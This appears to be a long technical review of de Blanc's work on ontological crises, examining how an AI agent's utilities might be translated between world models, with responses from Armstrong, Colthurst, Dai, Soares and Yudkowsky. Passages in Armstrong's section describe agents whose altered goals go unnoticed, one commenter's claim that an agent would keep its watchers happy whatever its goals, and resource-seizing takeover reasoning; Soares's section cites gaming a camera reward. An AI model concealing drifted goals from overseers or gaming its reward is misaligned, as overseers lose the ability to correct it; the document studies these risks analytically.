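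The corridor is a favourable case because the sensor identifies two of the five cells outright, including the one the agent wants, and the new model only adds one cell to the old one. De Blanc needed a case where people already agree on the answer to judge the result. The result shows that the criterion can match two models sensibly without using the names of their states, but not whether it can do so when the models describe the world in different terms, as classical and quantum physics do.

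De Blanc's paper contains only one method, which he runs on one corridor with one goal and never on the temperature example. This is less than he promises in the abstract, where he mentions "some concrete examples" and "some possible approaches" and says that he evaluates these methods on the examples.

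## What the criterion guarantees, where it fails and what it left open

De Blanc proves no theorem about his criterion, and one corridor is thin evidence that it generally picks good maps. His own desiderata make a better test. He wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, to be an isomorphism when the models are isomorphic, and to be nearly an isomorphism when they nearly are. (All the scores below use the corrected observation terms.)

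### What a good score guarantees

Renumbering the new states doesn't change the score, nor should it. It only reorders the rows and columns of the new model's matrices. If the columns of φ and the rows of ψ are reordered the same way, every divergence compares the same numbers as before.

An isomorphism, with ψ as its inverse, scores zero. No map can do better, because a divergence cannot be negative.

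Matching states exactly can fail when two models are almost isomorphic. Suppose heating always produces a warm room in the old model but has a 1% chance of failing in the new one. Matching cold with cold and warm with warm now scores infinity, because the old model gives a failure zero probability. If ψ instead sends each old state to the non-matching new state with 1% probability, the score falls to about 0.02 nats. φ can remain the exact matching, so the utilities don't change. Similar small mixtures, in φ as well where necessary, work for any small enough change to a model's probabilities, provided that both models can produce the same signals. At least one low-scoring map is then close to an isomorphism, though others may be nothing like one. But if the new model gives a 1% chance to a signal that no old state ever produces, every pair of maps scores infinity, so the criterion cannot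 choose among them, even if the models are otherwise identical.

A score of zero guarantees something else, which de Blanc doesn't mention. If the agent translates a new state with φ and then follows a fixed sequence of commands, both models give the same probability for each signal at each later step. For a single command x, the new model's probabilities for the next signal are A₁T₁ˣ. At zero score, T₁ˣ = ψT₀ˣφ and A₁ψ = A₀, so

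A₁T₁ˣ = A₁ψT₀ˣφ = A₀T₀ˣφ,

which are the old model's probabilities from the translated state. Repeating the substitution covers longer sequences. So if the designers had defined the utility of a state as the chance that its light is red, a zero-scoring map would preserve that goal exactly. The guarantee doesn't extend to goals about things that the signals leave open, a kind of goal that the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy took up from 2019.

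### Wrong maps with perfect scores

Suppose the old model has two hidden states that look the same, and a fair coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does. If the new model is an exact copy, matching each state with its copy scores zero, but so do other maps.

| φ | Utilities (1, 0) become |
|---|---|
| Identity: each state goes to its copy | (1, 0) |
| Swap: each state goes to the other's copy | (0, 1) |
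| Every entry ½ | (½, ½) |

The model predicts the same future from either state, so φ can send a new state to either of them, or to a mixture, without making any prediction worse. Every φ that sends each state to its own copy with the same probability a scores zero, and the utilities become (a, 1 − a). The designers' goal survives if a is above ½, reverses if a is below ½ and disappears if a is exactly ½. This can happen even when the models aren't exact copies. If the new coin lands on state 1 with probability 0.51, the map with every entry ½ still scores zero, and so does a map close to the identity.

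If the hidden state persists instead, the map with every entry ½ scores 4 ln 2, or 2.77 nats, for each command, because it discards information about the state that the model preserves. The identity and the swap both still score zero.

These ties are harmless as long as no command affects the hidden state. But suppose that "wait" leaves the state alone, "flip" changes it, and the agent is 90% sure that the hidden state is state 1. With utilities (1, 0) the agent should wait, and with (0, 1) it should flip. The 90% belief can't be used to choose between the maps, because de Blanc's finite state models contain no starting probabilities for the criterion to compare.

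Two models can score zero even when the commands do different things in each. For example, the new model could have the same two look-alike states, but with "wait" changing the state and "flip" leaving it alone. The models are not isomorphic, because each command must correspond to the one with the same name. Yet if φ is the identity and ψ is the swap, every imitation is perfect, because translating into the other model and back adds an extra swap that cancels the difference. The formula allows this because it doesn't require ψ to undo φ. De Blanc observed that round trips in the corridor example nearly recovered the starting state, but he did not require them to. A term that penalised bad round trips would exclude this case, but it would not break the tie between identity and swap when the models are copies.

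No refinement of the criterion could break that tie, because de Blanc's first two desiderata conflict here. Swapping the labels of the two new states leaves the model's matrices unchanged, so a rule that depends only on structure must return the same φ before and after the swap. That φ must treat the two new states alike, which an isomorphism never does. A rule could satisfy both desiderata only by returning a set of maps, and then something else would have to choose among them.

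### The comparison with bisimulation

De Blanc's criterion is stricter in one respect than bisimulation, the idea he took it from. In the standard definition, which Bacci, Fatmi and others use for models without commands, a bisimulation sorts states into groups. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) require the states in a group to have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group. In models with commands, these probabilities must match for every command. To compare two models, one pools their states and checks whether states from one share groups with states from the other. Fatmi and colleagues note that if all the states have the same label, they are all bisimilar.

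Suppose a coin lies in a sealed box and never moves. The old model leaves the coin out and has one state, while the new model has two, heads and tails. Both models predict the same signals forever, so all three states are bisimilar. Under de Blanc's criterion, φ has to send heads and tails to the one old state, and ψ sends that state back to heads with some probability p. The old model's imitation then gives the coin's actual side a probability of p if it is heads and 1 − p if it is tails, while the new model gives it 1. The divergences add up to −ln p − ln(1 − p). The smallest total that any choice of maps can reach is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats for each command, at p = ½.

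The penalty arises because ψ has to recover a detail that φ has discarded, and it grows with the amount of detail. For an object with ten possible positions in the box, it would be 10 ln 10, or about 23 nats, per command. The criterion penalizes irrelevant detail only when that detail persists from one step to the next. If the coin were tossed afresh at every step, the score would be zero, even though the models have different numbers of states.

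A one-way comparison, which uses φ but not ψ, would avoid this penalty. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same kind of model as de Blanc, except that each state gives one signal with certainty. They require a map to preserve the signals, and they require that translating a state and then making a transition gives the same result as making the transition and then translating. In de Blanc's notation, these conditions are A₁ = A₀φ and T₀ˣφ = φT₁ˣ. The map that ignores the hidden coin meets both exactly.

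De Blanc's approach handles slight changes in probability better than yes-or-no bisimulation does. In one of Fatmi and colleagues' examples, a fair coin and a slightly biased one are each tossed forever, with a point gained for tails and lost for heads. The fair coin's tally swings without limit in both directions, while the biased coin's eventually drifts off in one. Any bias makes the coins non-bisimilar, and the usual distance between them jumps from 0 to its maximum of 1. On de Blanc's criterion, matching a fair coin with a 51% one gives a mismatch of less than a thousandth of a nat per command, because he compares the models one step at a time. This suits his agent, which plans with the new model and uses the old one only for its utilities, so small errors in the old model don't build up in its plans.

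### Which errors count, and how much

As in the room example, ψ must be stochastic whenever the new model has more states than the old one and can reach all of them, because the score would otherwise be infinite. When the new model has fewer states, the same argument applies to φ, whose randomness directly affects the goal. For example, a machine in the old model might be off, running safely or running with a leak. A running machine springs a leak once in a million steps, and the leak lasts until the agent stops the machine. The agent can see only whether the machine is running. The utilities are 0 for off, 1 for running safely and −1,000 for leaking. The agent then learns that leaks are impossible and adopts a new model with two states, off and running.

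The translated utility of "running" is about −333, although one would expect it to be 1. The old model can reach the leaking state and the new one has to match it, so φ has to translate "running" as leaking with some probability q and as safe with probability 1 − q. Under the command "run", the new model always ends in "running". In the old model, the machine ends up safe if it was off, almost certainly safe if it was safe, and leaking if it was leaking. The divergences come to roughly −2 ln(1 − q) − ln q, which is smallest at q = ⅓. With that value of q, the agent leaves the machine off to avoid a leak, even though it no longer believes that a leak can happen.

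The leak gets a third of the weight because it is one of three equally weighted old states. Weighting states by how often they occur would help a good deal. If the agent stopped the machine every thousand steps, then under the old model it would be leaking for about 0.05% of its running time on average. With that weight, "running" would have a utility of about 0.5, and the agent would switch the machine on.

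The choice of φ does not depend on the utilities. This has some appeal because the same map works for every goal, and an agent cannot pick a translation because it makes the present state look good. But the chosen map may lose the distinction the designers cared about and instead keep one that improves predictions.

For example, an old model has two states, a healthy plant and a sick one, and the plant's condition never changes. A poor sensor reads "green" 51% of the time for a healthy plant and 50% for a sick one. In the new model, the plant's condition has a 1% chance of changing at each step. The new model also includes a coin that never moves inside a sealed box, so it has four states. With "wait" as the only command, two natural ways to match the models score as follows.

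| φ sends to "healthy" | Score in nats | Utility 1 for a healthy plant becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both states with a healthy plant | 2.81 | Utility of about 1 for a healthy plant |
| Both states with the coin showing heads | 2.55 | Utility 1 for heads |

The second map wins because the old model's two states last forever, and so does the coin, but the new model's plant does not. The penalty for getting the sensor wrong is only 0.0005 nats, because the sensor barely distinguishes the plants. An agent that used this map would stop caring about the plant and want the coin to show heads. (Matching "healthy" with tails scores the same.) If the sensor were right 90% of the time, the coin map would score 6.8 and lose easily.

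Work on planning uses rewards to help decide which states count as alike. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, first presented in 2004) groups two states together only if every action earns the same reward in both. In its four-state example, all the states are bisimilar when none of them earns a reward. Once one state earns even a tiny reward, it forms a group of its own, and other states separate according to their chances of reaching it. De Blanc could not adopt this definition as it stands, because the new states' utilities are what he is trying to find. He could penalise maps that mix old states with different utilities, but that would not penalise the coin map, which mixes no such states.

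### The problems that de Blanc listed

De Blanc ends with a list of technical and philosophical problems for others to solve. The first technical problem is how to handle an agent whose sensors or motors are replaced. His method requires both models to use the same signals and commands. If a thermometer replaces the light, A₁ and A₀φ describe different sets of signals, and the divergence between them is undefined. The search would also need a map between the signals, and another between the commands if the motors change too.

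Each extra map makes it easier to match the models wrongly. Suppose the agent moves to an identical four-cell corridor, but its sensors and motors both have new names. Matching the old left end with the new right end, and "left" with "right", fits perfectly. The goal of standing at the right end might then become standing at the left end. Zhang and colleagues' maps likewise assume a fixed set of signals and commands. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes a standard construction for changed commands, which pairs a map on states with a map on actions that may differ from state to state. But this construction requires matched state-action pairs to earn equal rewards, so it presupposes the utilities that de Blanc's agent lacks.

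When the two models use time steps of different lengths, only the conversion from longer steps to shorter ones is a problem. If the old model moves in minutes and the new one in seconds, the agent can apply the new model sixty times with the same command and compare the result with one step of the old. To predict a single second with the old model, it would need a matrix whose sixtieth power is the old transition matrix. Aurouet and Patilea (2025), in *Discrete-time Markov chains with random observation times*, met this problem while modelling banknote circulation, because banknotes are observed at irregular intervals. They point out that such a root may not exist, may not be a stochastic matrix, or may not be unique.

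If a two-state model switches states every minute, no two-state model with half-minute steps can reproduce it. If it stays in the same state from one minute to the next, a half-minute model that never switches and one that switches at every step are both valid. An agent could avoid taking matrix roots by comparing the models only over a period that is a whole number of steps in each, but it would then ignore whatever happens in between, including any change of command.

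The formula fails in two ways for continuous models, which include most models in physics. First, the criterion adds up one divergence per state, and a continuous model has infinitely many states, so someone must decide how much weight each region gets. Equal weight per degree of temperature is unequal weight on some other scales, so the result again depends on labels, which de Blanc wanted to avoid. Second, the KL divergence ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If one model puts a particle at exactly 2 metres and the other at exactly 2.001, the divergence is infinite, just as it would be if the positions were a kilometre apart. In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) extend their measure of similarity between states to continuous spaces, so the obstacle of continuity can be overcome, but their measure compares states within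 a single process that already has rewards.

### Searching larger models

De Blanc also asks how to find mappings efficiently between "larger, structured ontologies". Exact bisimulation is easy to compute, but approximate matching is much harder. To compute an exact bisimulation, a program starts with all the states in one group and keeps splitting groups whose members behave differently. According to Ferns and colleagues, the number of operations this takes is proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

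Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018), in *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*, look for the small Markov chain (a model with no commands) that is closest to a given larger one. They show that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Like de Blanc's formula, theirs multiplies unknown quantities together, and the best solvers they tried failed on chains with more than five states. Merging the two most similar states does not always give the best chain either. In their example, it gives a chain at distance at least ¼ from the original, although there is another at distance ⅙. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2026) recalls that a related problem, reordering one matrix to best fit another, is also NP-hard, because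 it includes the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once. De Blanc starts with both models fixed and allows stochastic maps, so neither result shows how hard his search is, but they give little reason to expect a fast general method.

A newer tool, optimal transport, avoids the local minima that were a problem for de Blanc's hill climbing. It runs two Markov chains side by side and pairs their random moves to minimize the total mismatch between them, giving later mismatches less weight. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, prove that this distance equals the usual bisimulation metric if the mismatch between two states is the difference in their rewards. They also write the problem as a linear program, in which every local minimum is global. Calo, Zhang and colleagues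 (2026), in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, point out that the solution includes two stochastic maps between the chains, much like φ and ψ. The distance weights states by how often the chains visit them, and the hidden coin adds nothing to it if the mismatch depends only on signals. The group's *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (2025) estimates the distances from observed transitions, without the transition matrices.

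This would improve the search more than it would improve the choice of goal. Someone still has to supply the mismatch between each old state and each new one. In one of Calo and colleagues' tests, the program correctly sorted 25 states into five groups of five, but the mismatch they gave it was zero exactly when a state was in the right group. The method still can't tell look-alike states apart, because every way of pairing them gives the same total mismatch. It currently handles only chains without commands, and its memory use grows with the square of each chain's size, which limits it to a few hundred states. For large models with internal structure, a search would probably have to match individual facts rather than whole states. Even then, one fact in the old model may correspond to a combination of many in the new one, as a temperature does to the motions of atoms.

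### Partial utilities and human values

De Blanc's first philosophical problem concerns the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in. He suggests removing the distinction by using a single large model, assigning utilities to only some of its states and having the agent generalise to the rest. The agent would no longer have to treat a new theory as a special event, but it would still have to choose among infinitely many utility functions that agree on the states with assigned utilities and differ on the others. To choose one, it needs to know which states are relevantly similar, and the standard measures of similarity in planning take rewards as given. If the large model contains the old and new models as separate parts, no sequence of commands leads from one part to the other, so the agent must still rely on the similarity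 of their structures alone.

The other philosophical problem is how people go on valuing things when they revise their picture of the world. De Blanc thinks we should find out which cognitive algorithms they use, and that this might help in building agents that maximise human values. One difficulty is that nobody has a person's utility function from before the change to compare with the one afterwards. Someone who gives up a belief in souls and still cares about other people may have translated an old value, or may have cared about people all along and only explained it in terms of souls. These possibilities suggest different algorithms, and behaviour alone may not distinguish them. A correct account of what people do also wouldn't show that they do it well, since people can lose values they would have wanted to keep.

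## First responses, 2011 to 2013

At first, few people took up de Blanc's questions. A user called jimrandomh posted the paper for discussion on LessWrong on 21 May 2011, two days after it appeared, and the post drew two comments, according to *Ontological Crisis*, the forum's index page for the subject.

The first commenter agreed that the problem was important. But to this commenter, choosing an ontology and upgrading from one to another seemed to involve so many hard philosophical problems that searching for specific algorithms looked "doomed or at least highly premature". The commenter also wondered whether de Blanc took the approach seriously or was using it only to teach.

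De Blanc had partly answered this in the paper, where he says that he means "not to close the book on ontological crises, but rather to open it". He did not think his method solved the problem, but that doesn't make an algorithm the right place to start. The best argument for starting there is that a formal proposal exposes problems that are hard to see in prose. For example, de Blanc's first two desiderata look harmless, but no rule can satisfy both when matching two identical models with look-alike states. The commenter's point about what the designers meant is stronger, because no better way of matching matrices would settle which sense of "warm" they had in mind in the room example.

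The second commenter, who had tried to read the paper several times, complained that it does not explain the choice of KL divergence. They liked the idea of looking for isomorphisms and minimising differences. But because the divergence is asymmetric, they wondered whether an agent using it would show "non-monotonic behavior in changing ontologies".

De Blanc had a good reason to treat the imitation as the approximation. If he had swapped the two arguments of the divergence, every pair of maps would have scored infinity on his own test. A move to the left can end in four cells of the new corridor but only three of the old one, so no pair of maps can reproduce the moves exactly. Every move has one certain outcome, so an inexact imitation always gives some probability to an outcome that the model rules out, which makes the swapped divergence infinite.

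That justifies the direction but not the choice of KL divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, so it would also have avoided infinite penalties. De Blanc doesn't explain why he didn't use it.

The commenter did not describe the behaviour they feared, but one candidate is an agent that changes its model and later changes back. Suppose the corridor agent wants to be in cell 2 of the four-cell model, uses φ to translate this goal to the five-cell model, and later uses ψ to translate it back. Its utilities change from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.85, 0.14, 0). After five such round trips, they are about (0, 0.57, 0.40, 0), and the agent only weakly prefers cell 2 to cell 3. Repeated averaging blurs the goal, and would do so under a symmetric divergence too. An agent can avoid this by always translating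 from its original utility function, as de Blanc planned.

### Armstrong's five outcomes

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who returned to the subject in the 2020s, posted an informal typology of AI ontology crises on 13 October 2011. He thought de Blanc's approach was sensible and asked what would happen if such a method failed.

His example is an agent that believes in Newtonian physics, wants to maximise pleasure over time, and then learns about relativity. It might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move. Both are possible because relativity splits "time" into several quantities. Someone travelling at 87% of the speed of light ages half as fast as the agent's clock runs, so 80 happy years take 160 years on that clock. An agent that counts pleasure by its own clock would want happy people to travel fast. If it instead counts the time each person experiences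 before some fixed date, it would want them to stay still. In Newtonian physics the two counts are always equal, so the designers would have had no reason to choose between them.

Armstrong ranks five possible results of a crisis by how dangerous they are.

| What happens to the agent | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| It can no longer understand the world | Very unlikely, since its own observations led it to the new model | None |
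| Its utilities are scrambled and it cannot influence them | Hard to say how likely | Low |
| Its utilities are scrambled but it can influence them | People may notice the change | Very high |
| It keeps its old utilities plus a lot of noise | People will find the change hard to notice | Maximal |
| It keeps its old utilities plus a little noise | Some built-in precautions may still work | High |

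Armstrong uses "noise" to mean changes that look random to people but make sense to the agent. He ranks a very noisy copy of the old goal above a completely alien one because an agent with alien goals might behave strangely enough to give itself away. One commenter replied that an agent as clever as a person would see the advantage of keeping the people watching it happy, whatever its goals. If so, people would be no more likely to notice the alien goal than the noisy one, and Armstrong would have little reason to rank it lower.

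The "low" rating drew more objections. Armstrong imagined an agent whose utilities depended on the fine details of a chaotic system, so that nothing it did would predictably raise or lower them. He expected such an agent to become "catatonic". Commenters answered that it would look for unlikely situations in which it could make a difference, or gather resources to find out whether any existed. One of them said that even an agent that cared only about moving a single speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if a planet meeting some very unlikely condition existed, would still take over the universe in case there was such a planet.

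The defence of Armstrong's rating was that he meant values that are impossible to influence, not just difficult, and that acting for the sake of one unlikely world would do harm in others. But the harm would have to cancel the benefit exactly, because if every ordinary action has the same expected utility, even a one-in-a-billion advantage decides what the agent does.

Another commenter doubted that an agent with an incoherent goal would simply stop. One of its subsystems, such as the one that manages memory, might do some planning of its own and, once the main goal no longer guided it, could end up controlling the whole agent. Designers would have to build in a safe shutdown beforehand.

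### Can an agent abandon its ontology?

Another comment on Armstrong's post questioned whether the crisis would happen at all. If the designers write the agent's prior (its initial probabilities for every hypothesis it can consider) and its utility function in the same ontology, then all its hypotheses are about things in that ontology, and it can never adopt a theory outside it. Strange observations will make the agent more and more confused, or, if the ontology is rich enough, it will model them in terms of things already in the ontology. In both cases the utility function still applies without translation.

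An agent that can only think about classical atoms might explain quantum experiments by supposing that a huge classical computer is calculating the results and feeding them to its sensors. A goal about how fast atoms move would then refer to the atoms of the imagined computer, and the agent might try to cool the computer rather than the room. The commenter conceded that a utility function written by people may no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended. An agent like this avoids the undefined utility function that worried de Blanc, but its designers get no warning that the meaning of its goal has changed.

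The objection holds against an agent that replaces one model with another, the simplified case used in most of de Blanc's paper. It is weaker against his practical plan, which is to translate the utilities to a whole family of models in advance. An agent built that way also never abandons its ontology, but its designers still have to solve the translation problem.

The same commenter expected an agent to need ways of generalising its values long before any change in physics, and thought that if these worked well until then, they would very probably keep working. Whether that is right depends on how much a change of ontology differs from more familiar generalisations. When an agent decides whether a new kind of building counts as a room, it can compare the building's walls and doors with those of other rooms. If a new theory doesn't include walls or doors among its basic terms, the agent has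 to find them before it can compare them.

### Colthurst's staircase

Thomas Colthurst raised two objections to the method itself, one small and one large, in a 2013 post on the social network Google+, which he copied to LessWrong in 2018.

A minor objection was that an agent shouldn't have to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity limits relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also shows how to combine velocities under that limit and how acceleration changes them. These rules agree with the old ones at low speeds, so a physicist who learns relativity also learns how Newtonian velocity relates to the new theory.

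This describes well how people practise physics, but physicists publish their theories with explanations attached. An agent that compares candidate models by how well they predict its observations learns which model to believe, but not which states in one model correspond to states in another. De Blanc also wants the utility function translated before the agent is switched on, when it has no evidence.

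Colthurst's larger objection is that the translated utilities can be too coarse. Suppose an agent thinks that the world is a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to get as far right as possible, so U(x) = x. It then finds that there are 100 positions, 0 to 99. The obvious φ divides by ten and rounds down, which maps new positions 30 to 39 to old position 3. Each of those ten positions gets a utility of 3, and position 40 gets 4. Because the translated utility rises in steps, an agent at position 90 has no reason to go on to 99. Colthurst compares this with aliasing, the jagged edges that appear when a coarse grid represents a smooth line. The agent's designers would presumably want something like U′(x) = x/10.

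To get it, he proposes a prior over utility functions, which says how plausible each one is as a goal before anyone looks at the old utilities. The agent picks the most plausible function whose average over the new states that φ sends to each old state equals the old utility. Colthurst suggests that the prior should favour

- smooth functions, which give similar utilities to states that are a few actions apart;
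- symmetric functions, which treat states alike if the agent's actions affect them in the same way;
- simple functions, which short and fast programs can compute.

His preferred answer narrowly fails this test, because the average of x/10 over positions 30 to 39 is 3.45, not 3. Subtracting 0.45 from every utility fixes this, and shifting all utilities by the same amount doesn't change any decision. The corrected function runs from −0.45 at position 0 to 9.45 at position 99. Position 99 therefore has a higher utility than anything in the old model, a result that de Blanc's averaging never allows.

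A reply to the 2018 copy pointed out that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the translated utility can change gradually from one new state to the next. The maps from de Blanc's corridor show this. If the four old cells have utilities (0, 1, 2, 3), so that the agent prefers to be further right, φ gives the five new cells utilities of about (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3). The middle cell gets 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2, and utility rises with every step to the right.

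The method can therefore avoid steps in the utility function, but it doesn't always. For a blind agent in the same corridor, one of the two better-scoring maps merges new cells 4 and 5, and the utilities become (0, 1, 2, 3, 3). The agent then has no reason to move from cell 4 to cell 5, which is a small version of Colthurst's staircase. In his own example, Colthurst chose φ by hand, and he gives no transition probabilities that could be used with the criterion to derive a different one.

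The two approaches can also be combined. Colthurst's averaging rule requires φ to send each new state to a single old one. A natural replacement is to require that the new utilities, averaged with the weights in ψ, equal the old ones. With the slightly improved corridor maps, in which old cells 2 and 3 each send 29% of their probability to the middle new cell, the smoothest symmetric solution is about (0, 0.80, 1.5, 2.20, 3). Its steps are nearly even, whereas de Blanc's φ alone gives steps of 1, ½, ½ and 1.

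The difficulty is where the prior comes from. Colthurst calls it the agent's "meta-preferences" and admits that this is only a name. Suppose designers make a robot cautious about gambling with one resource, and it later discovers a second. Colthurst thinks there is no predetermined right answer to whether it should be cautious with the second one too. That depends on its meta-preferences and on whether it can exchange one resource for the other. Smoothness isn't always desirable. A designer who wants a robot to stay on its own side of a property line wants utility to drop suddenly at the line.

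### How people manage

De Blanc had also asked how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) suggests that people mostly keep the old picture and add exceptions to it, rather than reinterpreting their values.

Dai begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, some school-level physics and a little psychology, and its utility function refers to those objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't provide one.

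People have long known about particles and still function. According to Dai, this is because their everyday model still consists of a self, other people and "dumb matter", and their values refer to those. In such a model, pain is a property attached to a person, and being selfish means treating the object labelled "self" differently. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. When everyday predictions fail, people use a formula from physics for that case and put the result back into the everyday model, so they never have to work out which movements of particles amount to pain.

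The agent in the room example could likewise keep its two states, cold and warm, with utilities 0 and 1, and add a rule that a room that has only just warmed up, if left alone, will be cold at the next step with probability 0.7 rather than 0.4. The agent would then predict better without having to give state 2 a utility. But every exception needs its own conditions, and enough exceptions would amount to a second model that the agent has never properly connected to the first.

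Dai doubts that this approach could cope with a future in which people have unusual kinds of minds, run as huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. The everyday model has no settled way to count such people, and better predictions would not provide one. The approach already has trouble with current cases. When a commenter asked for a serious problem in applying morality today, the example given was the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally.

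The evidence for Dai's account is mostly introspection, and he qualifies it with "as far as I can tell". A commenter on Armstrong's post the year before argued that people do go through such crises, but afterwards judge the change by their new values and see it as progress. Introspection might therefore mislead here, because someone whose values had shifted in this way could easily believe that those values had stayed the same.

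Another commenter argued that people already have a translation. One process turns the world into a person's everyday model, and another turns that model into a judgement of value. Running them in sequence gives a value to states of the world itself, however physics describes them. In de Blanc's terms, the person's own perception and understanding serve as φ. The idea is attractive because nobody has to discover the map by comparing matrices, but it also copies the person's mistakes. If someone else hides their pain well enough, that pain will be missing from the person's everyday model, and the combined process will value the situation as if there were no pain.

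The usual example of a human ontological crisis, and a clear one according to LessWrong, is a believer's loss of faith in God. Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because the person's new picture of the world still contains selves, other people and matter, and lacks only God. A commenter objected that someone who derives every duty from God's will would be left with no duties. The reply was that few people live by such a system, since believers often break what they take to be God's commands, and that those who lose their faith can keep the other values they already had. Someone who learned that there were no persons, only particles, could not rely on concern for other people in the same way.

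Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, and perhaps no principled method leads from them to physics. One commenter thought the problem instead has too many solutions, since many different translations would keep the robot collecting change in its original surroundings. Both could be right, because many people, as Dai notes, dislike arbitrariness in morality, and for them having many translations with no reason to prefer any one might be no better than having none.

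## From translating goals to locating them, 2014 to 2016

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. When its researchers published a technical agenda, they kept de Blanc's problem but dropped his method. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) poses the ontology identification problem in its discussion of world models. Given a world model and a goal stated in some ontology, the problem is how to find that ontology inside the model, and which kinds of model make this possible. The paper then discusses de Blanc in one sentence, saying that he "further motivates" the idea that agents need explicit mechanisms to cope with changes of ontology.

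De Blanc started from two complete models that predict the same signals. In MIRI's version, only the world model has to be complete, and it can be any computer program. The goal refers to things such as atoms but need not come with its own predictions. So there may be no second set of matrices to compare with the first, and someone has to find the atoms inside the program.

### Diamond inside a program

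Nate Soares reached this version of the problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), while looking for a formula to score how well any agent would achieve a given goal in an unknown world. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter already had a formula for rewards, which adds up the agent's rewards in every possible environment program and weights the programs as AIXI does. But it uses only the agent's inputs, so an agent rewarded for smiling faces in a video feed can score very well by fixing a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Soares concludes that a proper score has to depend on what happens in the world.

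In this setting, "what happens in the world" means a program plus a record of everything that passed between it and the agent. Soares picks a goal that seems as objective as possible, making diamond. The score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Computing it requires knowing which parts of the program's memory stand for carbon atoms. This difficulty exists before any model has changed, even for someone who only wants to grade the agent from outside.

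If the program simulates quantum physics, it should still contain something that corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. Soares expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases. He credits de Blanc with "a preliminary examination" of these questions and says the problem remains open.

He doesn't explain what de Blanc's method lacks, and it suits his setting well in one respect. Suppose one program stores the three states of the improved room model as 01, 10 and 11, and another flips every bit and stores them as 10, 01 and 00. A person searching the memory for "warm air" would have to learn each code separately. De Blanc's criterion gives the same answer for both, because changing the code only renumbers the states.

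The criterion has trouble when a program's memory holds more than the state of the world. A program that switches between those two codes at every step must also record which one is in use, so it has six states instead of three. Between this program and the plain three-state model, the obvious maps, which ignore the code, score 6 ln 2, or about 4.2 nats, for each command. φ discards the code, so ψ can only give each code even odds at the next step. The coin in the sealed box incurred the same penalty, and ordinary programs do a lot of such bookkeeping. The criterion also requires the old model to predict signals, which a definition of diamond does not do.

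### Going back to the training data

In *The Value Learning Problem*, a companion report on systems that learn what to value, Soares (2015) returns to an agent that changes its model and credits de Blanc with introducing ontology identification. In his example, programmers who know only atomic physics train a system on outcomes labelled with the amount of diamond in each. They inspect the system's first world model and hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in it. The system then develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon in the new model, so the system rates every outcome there the same.

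The agent would keep acting, but Soares points out that its choices would depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. It would choose the plan that made the most diamond in that unlikely case, whatever the plan did to the nuclear world. Armstrong's critics had made a similar argument about his "catatonic" agent.

As a remedy, Soares tentatively suggests going back to the training data. The system infers what in the world produced each labelled example. When it finds a better model, it repeats the inference and attaches each label to the cause it finds there, so it never has to compare the old model with the new one. This has an advantage over de Blanc's translation, which can only pass on distinctions in the old model. If the new model separates two things that the old one merged, the original examples may show which of them the programmers meant.

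But each example has many causes. A picture labelled "diamond" depends on a diamond, a camera and a programmer's decision, and the system could attach the label to any of them. Soares says that formalising the idea would take new insights. He suspects that the missing insight is a way to learn models with several levels, since people rarely think about the things around them atom by atom, and their goals seem to belong at the higher levels.

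### The diamond maximiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, developed the example furthest in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work he had started. He separates two kinds of ignorance. Programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know this but be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. He assumes the agent has unlimited computing power in order to set other difficulties aside.

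Ordinary AIXI can't pursue diamonds even then, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and only their inputs and outputs have a known meaning. Yudkowsky therefore considers a variant called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of classical atoms. These simulations store carbon atoms in a known format, so a simple function can measure the amount of diamond in any of them. For each action, the agent averages this amount over its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. It can also convert the simulated light that falls on its webcam into predicted webcam data.

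Our universe isn't made of classical atoms, but the agent has no hypothesis in which physics is fundamentally quantum. A commenter on Armstrong's post had expected such agents to fit new evidence into their old ontology. This one does so by treating the evidence as the output of an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

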